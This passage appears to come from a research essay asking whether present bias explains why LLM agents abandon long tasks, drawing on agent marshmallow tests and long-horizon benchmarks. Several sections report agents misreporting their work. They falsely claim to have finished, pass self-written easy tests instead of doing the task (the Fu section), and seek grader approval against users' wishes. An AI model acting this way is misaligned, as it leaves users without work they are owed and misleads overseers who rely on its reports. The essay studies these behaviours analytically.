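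Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used paired questions like this to test 20 LLMs for 30 biases, and found each bias in at least some models. The two questions in a pair differ only in a detail designed to bring out the bias. For present bias, that detail would be whether the sooner payment comes immediately or after a delay. Because the order of options strongly affects some models, a researcher would also have to ask each question with the options in both orders.

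Some existing studies include questions that could help separate β from δ. *Sparks of Rationality* sometimes delays the sooner payment too, and Mazyaki and colleagues give examples both with an immediate payment and with two delayed ones. But Mazyaki and colleagues report a single discount factor that combines β and δ for each condition. If answers are as disorderly as those in *Sparks of Rationality*, even a well-designed pair of questions might not give a meaningful β.

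### The marshmallow experiment

A questionnaire presents one decision at a time, whereas an agent on a long task has to keep choosing to continue. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) tested something closer to this, using a version of the Stanford marshmallow test. In the original test, preschool children could eat one treat immediately or wait for a larger reward, usually two treats.

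The agent's version has 20 steps. At each step, the agent receives a message with the number of minutes that have passed and must answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns one point and ends the run, while waiting until the end earns two. No real time has to pass, and the agent has no other work to do.

Bogdanov and colleagues varied four things, which gave 64 conditions. The agent was either alone or able to see what other agents had done. In the prompt, they described it as a child, an adult or a senior, or gave no age. They also described it as craving marshmallows, liking them or being neutral about them, or left this out. Finally, they either allowed or required the agent to ask itself questions at each step, up to a maximum of three.

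The experiment consisted of 84,540 runs on eight models, most of them small or already old: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-3.1, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small. The agent claimed the marshmallow early in 17.6% of runs. That figure is probably an average of the rates for each condition, because the 14,025 recorded claims are 16.6% of all runs.

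About a third of the claims came at the first decision. The average run lasted 16.5 steps, and since 82% of runs continued to the end, those that ended in a claim must have averaged about five steps. Bogdanov and colleagues give a median of 17 minutes for the runs that ended in a claim. That median is hard to reconcile with the five-step average and may include runs in which the agent never claimed.

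They describe three patterns in the hazard rate:

- GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku rarely claimed at any point. In one of the few exceptions, GPT-4o-mini waited until minute 17 and then ate the marshmallow.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite claimed mostly in the first two or three minutes.
- Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise between minutes 14 and 19.

The grouping is rough. For example, the paper places Qwen3-235B among the reliable models in one part and among the early claimers in another.

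Personas had by far the largest effects. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of claiming at a given step under two conditions. A ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high. The right-hand column comes from *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), which reports 19,200 runs of the same experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone.

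| Comparison | All eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Child rather than adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior rather than adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Neutral about marshmallows rather than craving them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Compulsory rather than optional questions | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Alone rather than seeing other agents | 0.99 | 0.78 |

In the Gemini runs, the agent claimed early 24.1% of the time, including 12.5% at the first decision. When Manakina and colleagues removed the age and the attitude to marshmallows from the prompt, almost every agent waited until the end. The two papers report nearly the same number of claims for Gemini, so they probably share these runs and aren't independent evidence.

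### What the β–δ rule predicts

An agent with n steps left before the two-point reward can take 1 point now or wait for a reward it values at 2βδ^n. It claims if

2βδ^n < 1.

Each step of waiting reduces n and makes the later reward more attractive. An agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.98 values the later reward at 0.80 when it is 20 steps away, so it claims the sooner reward at once. If the harness had forced it to wait for the first 11 steps, the later reward would have been worth slightly more than 1, and the agent would have waited the other nine.

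An agent with no noise in its choices will therefore never claim after it has waited once. This is also true for a sophisticated agent, which correctly predicts that it will be even more willing to wait later, and for a hyperbolic one, because a reward gains value under either rule as it gets closer.

Early claims fit the model, but they don't distinguish present bias from plain impatience. An agent claims at the first step if β is below 0.5 with δ = 1, or if δ is below about 0.966 with β = 1. Waiting to the end is weak evidence against present bias, because it shows only that β is at least 0.5. An agent with β = 0.52 and δ = 1 would always wait for the second marshmallow, but could still abandon a 100-step progress task, where the threshold for β is about 0.54 when α = 2.

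Neither random errors nor present bias easily explains why Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small claimed more often near the end. Random errors could produce an occasional late claim, but they should become rarer as waiting becomes more attractive. Present bias could explain the rise if the last minutes were harder to wait through than the earlier ones, as in a task with the hard step at the end, but nothing in the rules makes them harder.

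The sharp early peak does not fit perfectly either. With δ = 0.98, the value of waiting rises by only about 2% per step, so an agent that is nearly indifferent at the first step should still be nearly indifferent at the second. A mixture of agents explains the peak better. If agents with a child persona tend to claim immediately and agents without a persona almost never claim, the group's hazard will fall quickly once the impatient agents have left.

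A small change to the experiment could separate β from δ. Suppose the agent can't claim before minute 5, and the researcher asks it at the start what it will do then. Both rewards are still in the future, so an agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.98 compares 2 × 0.98^15 = 1.48 with 1 and plans to wait. At minute 5, the single marshmallow is immediate and the later reward is worth 0.6 × 1.48 = 0.89, so the agent claims the single marshmallow, whereas an exponential discounter would stick to its plan.

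### Preference or imitation

LLMs learn from text written by people, including stories about temptation and descriptions of these experiments, so an impatient answer may come from the model continuing a familiar kind of text rather than from any preference. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original studies but could not rule out that the models had memorised them. They also warn that their method assumes LLMs would do what they say they would do.

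The marshmallow results give this objection considerable support. Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the reasons agents gave just before claiming. In the first few minutes, 43% of the reasons were about impulse or craving. In the last few minutes, only 16% were, while 42% involved weighing costs against benefits and 20% mentioned fatigue. Agents with a child persona wrote mostly about craving, and those with a senior persona mostly about costs and benefits.

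Bogdanov and colleagues think the shift most likely arises because LLMs have learned how people write about self-control, although the task also makes fatigue a more natural excuse after 15 minutes than after one. They don't claim that the models get tired of waiting. They add that the written reasons may not reflect what produced the decision, that differences between personas may come from the prompt rather than the model, and that the task is no substitute for tests in real use.

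Human-like answers can't settle whether LLMs discount the future, because a model that only imitates people would give them too. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model that predicts human preferences this well could also reproduce human impatience when a prompt calls for it.

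Some evidence also suggests that the answers depend on more than surface wording. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that one version of Qwen3-4B represents time horizons in its middle and upper layers. When they altered the activity in some of these layers, the odds of the model favouring a long-term option over a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4. But when a prompt set a time limit of one to five years, the model nearly always chose whichever option was listed first. It appears to represent time internally but to have no stable preference between sooner and later outcomes.

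A tendency's stability matters more than its origin for predicting when agents quit. An agent that learned from human writing to give up would still leave the work unfinished. But models almost never claim the reward early when the prompt contains no persona, and a typical work prompt doesn't include a persona like that of a child who craves sweets.

One way to test for imitation would be to replace the marshmallow story with a neutrally worded task and vary the payoff for waiting. Offered 1 point now, an agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 would wait for 2 points, which it values at 1.6, but not for 1.1, which it values at 0.88. An agent that was only following the moral of the marshmallow story would wait in both cases.

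## Where long-running agents stop, and the competing explanations

The marshmallow test requires waiting but no work, so it reveals little about how an agent behaves halfway through a long task. Benchmarks published in 2026 give agents hours of work, and a few record how each run ended. In those records, agents often stop before finishing, with time or budget left. Present bias is one of several possible reasons.

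### Who ends the run

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a program that analyses climate data. Each run could last up to 90 minutes. A hidden grader scored the result from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress, and a pass required at least 0.95. Only 6.4% of runs passed. In most of the failed runs, the agent was still working when the time ran out.

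In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) found the opposite pattern in agents that help simulated patients get care. In one case, the agent has to find out which insurance plan pays for a new walker, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. Fourteen models attempted 47 cases three times each, with up to 150 actions per run. Most of the runs that missed a required outcome ended because the agent closed the case itself.

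*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their own abilities into cheap, scalable products within a token budget. Its count includes all runs, whether or not the product was good.

| Source | Runs counted | Agent ended the run | Run hit a limit | Other endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 660 failed | 124 (19%) | 518 (78%) | 18 (3%) |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | 1,053 failed | 744 (71%) | 219 (21%) | 90 (9%) |
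| *Agent in a Bottle* | 60, failed or not | 39 (65%) | 21 (35%) | none |

The 17 models in the first row left 732 runs unsolved, so the 660 probably come from an earlier, smaller set of models.

The limits probably explain much of the gap between 19% and 71%. The command-line runs lasted 89 minutes on average, almost the whole allowance. The patient-care agents used between 46 and 127 steps on average, depending on the model. A tight limit ends many runs before the agent has a chance to quit, which survival analysis calls censoring.

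Models also differ a lot in when they stop on the same tasks. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's failed patient-care runs ended before the 150-action limit, while Inkling reached the limit in 54% of its runs. Vasudevan and colleagues think a higher limit might help models like Inkling but is unlikely to help those that stop early. In 97% of the early stops, the agent had already carried out at least one operation, such as placing an order or submitting a form, so few of them were refusals to begin.

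### Admitted failures and false finishes

When an agent ends a run itself, it may admit failure or claim success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used lists of typical phrases to sort the last messages of 1,730 failed customer-service runs from eight model families. Of these messages, 616 (36%) were false claims of success, 753 (44%) were admissions of failure and 361 (21%) were unclear. Human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs. The admissions include messages in which the agent passes the customer to a human colleague or asks whether to proceed, so not all of them are quits.

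In the patient-care runs, reviewers read the agents' closing reports without knowing the outcome. Of the 717 reports that clearly said the task was complete, 233 (32%) came from runs with required work unfinished. Claude Opus 5's claims of completion were correct 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reviewers' labels are somewhat uncertain, because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately and others had to settle their disagreements.

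Li and colleagues define a false finish more narrowly, as an agent stopping by itself with a score of at least 0.75. Only 14 of the 124 early stops qualify. On one legal task, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. In contrast, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11 when it stopped early. Leaving a few hidden errors in a nearly complete job is a different problem from leaving most of the job undone.

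### Stopping with time left

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 tasks of different sizes in seven simulated business settings, such as finance and logistics, and ran five models on each, for 5,250 runs. They measured a task's size by the number of tokens a reference program exchanged with the tools while completing it, and sizes ranged from about 64,000 to a million tokens. The agent could make somewhat more tool calls than the reference program needed.

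Agents completed 90% of the goals on the smallest tasks and 47% on the largest. Liu and colleagues then looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest tasks and 54.0% on the largest, the agent stopped after meeting fewer than a quarter of the goals, with over half of its tool calls left.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in these studies and extends the benchmark to 77 tasks and three hours per run. The harness now checks every claim of completion and resumes the run if the claim is false. GPT-6 Astra made its first claim after a median of seven minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol after eight. Seven minutes is about ten steps at the pace of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on one group of tasks. In runs they never solved, GPT-6 Astra claimed completion 24 times on average and GPT-5.6 Sol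 17 times. Across all 15 models, 92% of claims came from runs that never passed.

Other models, including Grok 4.6 and Hunyuan hy4, often waited between 90 minutes and two and a half hours before their first claim. Some of this difference comes from slower steps. Hunyuan hy4 takes over two minutes per step, so 90 minutes is about 40 steps.

In the closed-form model, most of a present-biased agent's quits come late if goals and rewards vary widely. A first claim to have finished after 4% of the available time is much earlier than that. But the comparison is loose, because these agents said they had finished rather than giving up, and the harness then made them continue.

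#### Persistence and scores

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 tasks with no fixed end point. In each task, the agent gets a correct but poor piece of work, such as a slow program, and has two to 12 hours to improve it. Seventeen models attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68 out of 1, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50. GPT-5.4 scored 0.36 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.35. Xu and colleagues attribute these two scores mainly to the models stopping too early.

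One two-hour task was to speed up a calculation that took about 750 milliseconds. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the program and measured the result 44 times, and after about 40 minutes had cut the time to 18 milliseconds. A human expert's version took 100 milliseconds. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and stopped.

Models that took more steps and ran longer tended to score higher. Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt. Success may also partly cause persistence, because an agent that keeps finding improvements has a reason to continue. Persistence doesn't fully explain the scores, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with a median of 12 steps per run, compared with 57 for Claude Opus 4.6. Stopping early on such a task isn't quite abandonment, because the agent has no target to miss unless it sets one.

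The harness affected persistence too. Xu and colleagues repeated 25 of the tasks with four models on a harness that instructed the agent to keep optimising and not to submit at the first pass. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64 on it, compared with 0.21 on a lightweight harness. GPT-5.4, one of the models that tended to stop early, scored 0.03 lower on it than on the standard harness. The harness and the instructions changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of being told to persist.

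### What the records leave out

Most benchmarks report only how success rates fall as tasks get longer, which does not show that agents choose to quit. An agent that works until the last step and then makes one fatal mistake lowers the success rate as much as one that gives up after ten steps.

Studies that classify failures don't always separate quitting from other failures either. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected over 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success rates stayed fairly steady as tasks grew longer, then dropped sharply at a length that differed by area.

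A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. Misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment, bad plans and the build-up of earlier errors made up 72.5% of them. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, ignored constraints and information lost from the agent's memory. No category covers choosing to stop, so an abandoned run has to go under one of the seven.

Xu and colleagues inspected 302 runs that scored zero and grouped early give-ups with wrong answers under "capability gap". Advani also analysed older models on a benchmark of everyday apps and left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without reporting success or failure. Some of those runs may have been the clearest cases of abandonment in the data.

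In *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), the harness itself ended a run when the agent made the same tool call three times within six steps, used more than 120,000 input tokens, or still answered without a tool call after three reminders. The success rates don't show how often each of these happened.

### The competing explanations

Five explanations compete with present bias, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

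| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Constant chance of error at each step | Success falls geometrically with the number of steps, and agents have no special reason to stop early |
| Degradation as the context fills | Failures depend on how much text the agent has to read, and a shorter context helps if it keeps the important information |
| Training to satisfy a grader | Agents stop soon after an easy check passes, and less often when they expect a thorough one |
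| Correct judgement that the task is infeasible | Agents openly admit failure, mostly on tasks that more time would not have helped them finish |
| Overestimating their own work | Agents confidently claim completion with work undone, and continue if they see what is missing |
| Present bias | Agents that planned to finish quit although they know what remains and have learned nothing new |

More than one explanation can apply to the same run. For example, an agent might lose part of its task list when the context fills and then overestimate how much it has done.

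### A constant chance of error

If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. With r = 0.99, an agent completes 13% of 200-step tasks, the same share as the agent described earlier with a 1% chance of quitting at each step. Success rates at different task lengths therefore cannot show whether agents fail because they make errors or because they quit.

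*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the formula on nine models, most of them old or small, in 10,664 runs. The tasks were simple and had exact answers, such as tracking account balances or editing a string of letters. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop.

But the chance of error rose during long runs. Agents got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last. Only one task required the agent to choose its own tool calls, which it used to follow a hidden chain from one link to the next. Some success rates on that task fell much faster than the formula predicts. The last column below shows the success rate that a constant error rate would give for 16 steps, which is the square of the rate for eight.

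| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably a rough estimate from about 15 runs. Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from a mistake, which would make later steps less reliable. In 21% of runs, the agent also wrote at least one message that the harness could not parse as an action.

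Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models 23,392 times on 396 tasks, which they grouped by how long each task would take a person. On average, the models completed 76% of the short tasks, 60% of the medium ones, 51% of the long ones and 52% of the very long ones. They argue that this decline is faster than geometric. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks, so if a long task counts as four short ones, it should complete 33% of long tasks, but it completed 22%.

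By the same rule, however, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than a constant error rate predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, was predicted to complete 74% but completed 85%. The factor of four is also doubtful, because human time is a poor guide to the number of steps. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. As tasks got longer, average partial-credit scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks, but from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks.

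A constant error rate fits the evidence worst when agents fail near the start of large tasks, because adding work to the end of a task would not then affect the beginning. In a research environment, one of the *SkillHorizon* settings, agents completed fewer total rounds of work on larger tasks than on smaller ones. In Khanal and colleagues' tests, GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish even the first part of the task in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. The first parts of the longer tasks may be harder, but the size of the whole task may also change how the agent works from the start.

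A constant error rate also doesn't explain why an agent submits a final answer when it has over half its tool calls left. A mistake may make the answer wrong, but something else has to make the agent stop.

### A filling context

Models use information less reliably when they have to find it in a long text. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. In one study it describes, agents that completed 40% to 50% of short web tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of other activity. The agents lost track of the goal and repeated the same actions, even though the information they needed was still in the context window.

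Mittal tried to separate the length of the context from the number of steps. In one condition, agents received the same operations over the same number of turns but saw only recent messages and a summary of the current state. Success fell faster with this shortened history, though shortening it should have helped if long contexts were the main problem. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and by 0.50 with the shortened one.

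This result doesn't show that long contexts are harmless. The shortened history also removed the agent's own earlier reasoning, so losing that information may have outweighed the benefit of having less to read. And these runs had at most 32 steps, far fewer than it takes to fill a modern context window.

Better evidence comes from the patient-care benchmark, whose harness rewrites a case file after every action. The file lists the facts the agent has found and their sources, the parties it can contact, the results of its actions and the number of actions left. Agents could see this file at every step, yet they ended 71% of the failed runs themselves. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra's first claims came about ten steps into a run, when there was probably little history to lose.

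A full context could still matter on the largest tasks. In *SkillHorizon*, the harness replaces older messages with a summary once the input reaches 200,000 tokens. The share of failed answers with most of the work undone and most of the tool calls unused rose from 2.4% on 64,000-token tasks to 15.3% on 256,000-token tasks and 54.0% on million-token tasks. This pattern would fit agents losing information when the harness summarises, but it would equally fit agents being put off by the amount of work, because larger tasks involve more summarising and more work. An agent may also wrap up early because it expects to run out of context.

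### A guess about the grader

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and an automatic grader rewards the results it accepts. If the grader checks only part of the work, the model may learn to do only that part.

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu draws on experience training such agents to describe this behaviour. The agent guesses in its written reasoning which tests the evaluation will run, writes a couple of easy tests of its own, makes them pass and declares the task done. In an example Fu borrows from Google DeepMind, an agent wrote a test that gave the program an empty list, then wrote a useless program that passed by always returning an empty list.

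Fu distinguishes this from cheating, since the agent doesn't tamper with the tests or exploit a bug in the grader. It also differs from present bias, because an agent that aims from the start to pass an easy check, and stops once it has, is following its plan. Showing the agent in advance how much work the whole task requires, or dividing the reward into parts, wouldn't change its behavior unless the checks also became stricter.

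The early stops in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* fit this account. The agent can see a few simple checks, but harder, hidden checks determine most of the score. Seven models stopped at nearly the same point on the same legal task, which suggests that something about the task, such as a gap between the visible and hidden checks, ended those runs. If the cause were differences in patience, the models would have stopped at different points.

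In Advani's customer-service runs, false finishes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check independently whether the problem is fixed. Agents may claim success less often when someone can check the claim. They may also learn from the customer that the problem remains, which would correct an honest mistake equally well. Advani notes that telecom was the only setting with such a check, and that more are needed to establish the cause.

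The evidence for this explanation is still limited. Fu gives no counts and considers the reason for the behaviour unclear. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving agents the same task with different descriptions of the final check, such as a quick look at the output or a full audit, and comparing when they stop.

### A sound decision to give up

If agents stopped because they could see that a task was impossible, no theory of bias would be needed.

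The tasks in these benchmarks were possible. Vasudevan and colleagues had a program find a route to every required outcome in each case, then follow it using only the agent's tools and information. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, every task has a solution that earns the full score. But a task can be too hard for a particular agent, and then stopping early saves money. In version 2.0, between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one.

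But an agent that gave up after one hour would have missed 42% of the tasks solved in the same experiment, and giving up after two hours would have missed 21%.

Some of the agents in *SkillHorizon* that stopped with "over half" of their tool calls left may have had no realistic chance of finishing, although those that stopped much earlier did. The limit on calls is at most 1.5 times what the reference program needed. Suppose an agent has met just under a quarter of the goals and used just under half of its calls. It then has at most about three quarters of the reference number left for just over three quarters of the work, so it could barely finish even at the reference program's pace.

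To decide well whether to quit, an agent needs a good forecast of what finishing would take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading agents could predict, at each step, how much more of their budget they would need, and warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between general ability and budget awareness. In an extreme case of poor judgement reported in *Agent in a Bottle*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite submitted a partial file of 49 answers and reported the job done with almost 4.95 million tokens left in its budget.

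Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a verified route for each case. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reached every outcome without breaking a rule in 91.5% of runs, up from 29.8%, and Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 97.2%, up from 44.0%. They conclude that the models mainly struggle to find a route and can usually follow one they are given.

This is strong evidence that the agents could do the work, but it doesn't show why they had stopped. A route shows the agent what to do next and what remains, and it saves the effort of searching. The improvement could therefore come from better planning, from noticing unfinished work or from having less work to do. A present-biased agent would also finish more often if finishing became easier. To separate these effects, a researcher could give some agents only a list of the required outcomes, without the steps.

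### Overestimating finished work

An agent may stop because it wrongly believes it has finished. This explanation doesn't assume that the agent dislikes effort, and it fits the many cases where agents confidently claim to have finished better than the other explanations do.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested this by starting agents from a point where part of the work was missing but still recoverable. With an ordinary controller, the agents stopped too early in 40 of 66 runs. With one that allowed them to stop only if they could supply evidence that the work was complete, they never stopped too early. That result follows almost by definition, because the rule forbids stopping without evidence. On three types of fault that were new to the system, the rule removed all six early stops but raised the number of properly supported completions only from 30 to 31 out of 36.

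Advani found that false finishes made up a larger share of failures on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration. Overconfidence can explain this. Present bias would more naturally produce false finishes on hard tasks, because it predicts more quitting when a lot of effort remains. More reasoning did not prevent false finishes. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of any model in the customer-service data, at 79% of its failures, and its written reasoning tended to justify the claim of completion instead of checking it.

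Honest overestimation is a less convincing explanation for the repeated claims of completion in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. After its first claim fails, the agent has good reason to doubt the next one. Yet GPT-6 Astra made 24 claims in an average unsolved run, and MiniMax M3 made 58. A false claim doesn't end the run in this harness, so an agent can use claims to test its work. The share of claims that came from runs that never passed, 92%, therefore overstates how often agents sincerely believe they are done.

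Present bias could explain why an agent abandons a task only if the agent knew that work remained. Advani's 753 admitted failures may include some runs like this. Vasudevan and colleagues' patient-care runs may too, since the agent listed both finished and unfinished work in 34% of the closing reports, which they left out of their count of completion claims. Some of these agents may have had good reasons to close the case, such as a delivery already on its way. Others may have had dozens of actions left and a known list of things to do.

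Calling those runs time-inconsistent would also require a record of what the agent originally intended. The patient-care benchmark may contain one, because it has a tool that lets agents write and update a plan. Comparing the first plan with the closing report would show which agents had meant to do the work they left undone.

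## Which assumptions of the model hold for an LLM agent

Suppose the first plan and the closing report of a run showed that an agent had meant to finish its task, had learned nothing new and had quit anyway. Its behaviour would be time-inconsistent, but present bias would still be only one possible cause. Economists built the β–δ model for people, and the argument for applying it to an LLM agent needs seven premises:

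1. Each step costs the agent something.
2. Finishing the task is worth something to it.
3. It gives the current step more weight than later ones.
4. It makes a new plan at every step and expects to keep to it.
5. Doing the work in a burst costs more than spreading it out.
6. Progress accumulates and never falls.
7. Stopping is a choice.

Kleinberg and Oren's graphs do not require the assumptions about bursts and steady progress, but the formulas for the threshold β0, the best goal and the best reward schedule do.

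The claim that present bias explains why LLM agents abandon long tasks has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is that the model describes a mechanism, in which something in the agent weighs the next step against the rest of the task and discounts the rest by β. The weaker version is that agents stop about when the model predicts for some value of β, whatever the cause.

### What a step costs

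Present bias means giving too much weight to immediate burdens, such as the fatigue and lost evenings of writing a thesis. An LLM agent has no free time to lose, and somebody else pays for its tokens, so it may have no such burdens to overweight.

Training may give an LLM agent a substitute for the human dislike of effort. If reinforcement learning penalizes longer attempts, the agent learns to act as though each step were a burden, and it may keep doing so after training, when the penalty no longer applies.

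Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the exact penalty behind one commercial coding agent. The score falls by

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a run, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With the illustrative values k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first unit of x costs 0.83 and the hundredth only 0.10. Cursor chose a curve that flattens because extra effort is more noticeable on a quick request than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls.

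Other developers penalise length in different ways. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) describes a scheme that gives 1 point for a correct result, subtracts 0.2 if the run times out or reaches the step limit, and also penalises length. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers a method that estimates a question's difficulty from the share of attempts that succeed, and penalises length less on hard questions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes DAPO, a method whose penalty starts only above a set length and then grows.

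Pressure to be brief can go too far. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the developers of Light-R1 limited the bonus for short correct answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training. Fortune (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, audited nearly 7,000 sessions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in April 2026 and concluded that it had become "lazy". Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise, so it is hard to tell how much that attempt contributed.

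Training can plausibly attach a penalty to each step, but a penalty alone doesn't produce the kind of quitting that present bias explains. Suppose success on the booking task earns 1 point and each step deducts 0.002. At the start, the 200 steps would deduct 0.4 points, so the task is worth doing if the chance of success is above 40%. After 120 steps, the other 80 would deduct 0.16, so continuing is worthwhile if the chance is above 16%. An agent that had good reason to start would therefore quit only after learning that its chance of success had fallen a lot.

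### What finishing is worth

Training also rewards finishing. *Agent World Model* (2026), for example, gives 1 point for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and nothing otherwise. But the agent receives no points when it works for a user, and a reward in training doesn't have to become the agent's goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An LLM agent trained to finish tasks might have learned only to write the kind of report that usually comes at the end of a task.

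Some models seem to pursue reward while they work. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research study reward-seeking, which Fu describes as a model forming a picture of its grader and adapting its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Fu reports that in a training run aimed only at coding ability, later versions of the model increasingly did what they expected the grader to reward, even against the user's wishes. The researchers also trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit graders. Apollo Research reports that this version's behaviour shifted in the grader's favour by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

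This evidence supports the premise, but it changes what the reward R stands for. If the agent values the grader's approval and expects only a superficial check, it can collect R before finishing the task, so it would stop early even with β = 1.

Points for partial completion have a similar effect. Suppose a small part of the task takes 0.02 in effort and earns 0.1, while the whole task takes 0.95 in effort and earns 1. The net reward is then 0.08 for stopping early and 0.05 for finishing, so an agent without present bias would plan from the start to stop early. An observer who assumed the agent wanted to finish would mistake this plan for abandonment.

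### Whether the current step counts for more

Reinforcement learning has its own discount factor, γ, which plays the role of δ. *IterResearch* (2025), a paper on a research agent, sets γ to 0.995 and gives each step the final reward multiplied by 0.995 for every step that remains. The third step of a successful run receives 99% of the reward if the run takes five steps and 91.8% if it takes 20. In a 200-step run, the first step would receive 37% of the reward, or less than 0.01% if γ were 0.95.

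Agents trained this way finish sooner, which is often an improvement. In *GEM* (2025), a small model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With a smaller discount factor, it needed fewer guesses, approaching the best possible average of about 5.6. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that mild discounting shortened a model's answers without reducing their accuracy, but that stronger discounting could reduce it.

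The loss can be large on tasks that need many steps. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents of three sizes to complete everyday tasks across several apps. Raising the factor from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of completed tasks from 68% to 72% for the smallest agent, 68% to 78% for the middle one and 65% to 79% for the largest. With 0.95, the two smaller agents' runs were 9% and 20% shorter than those of agents trained by a standard method, and the losses were mainly on medium and hard tasks. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax".

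The length tax is the clearest evidence that a training choice can make agents stop too soon. However, it makes them impatient, not time-inconsistent. Suppose an agent can hand in a rough version worth 0.5 at step 10 or a complete version worth 1 at step 30. The table shows how two agents value these options.

| Agent | At the start: rough, complete | At step 10: rough, complete | Plan and outcome |
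|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 0.30, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.36 | Plans the rough version and hands it in |
| Present-biased, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 0.27, 0.44 | 0.50, 0.49 | Plans the complete version but hands in the rough one |

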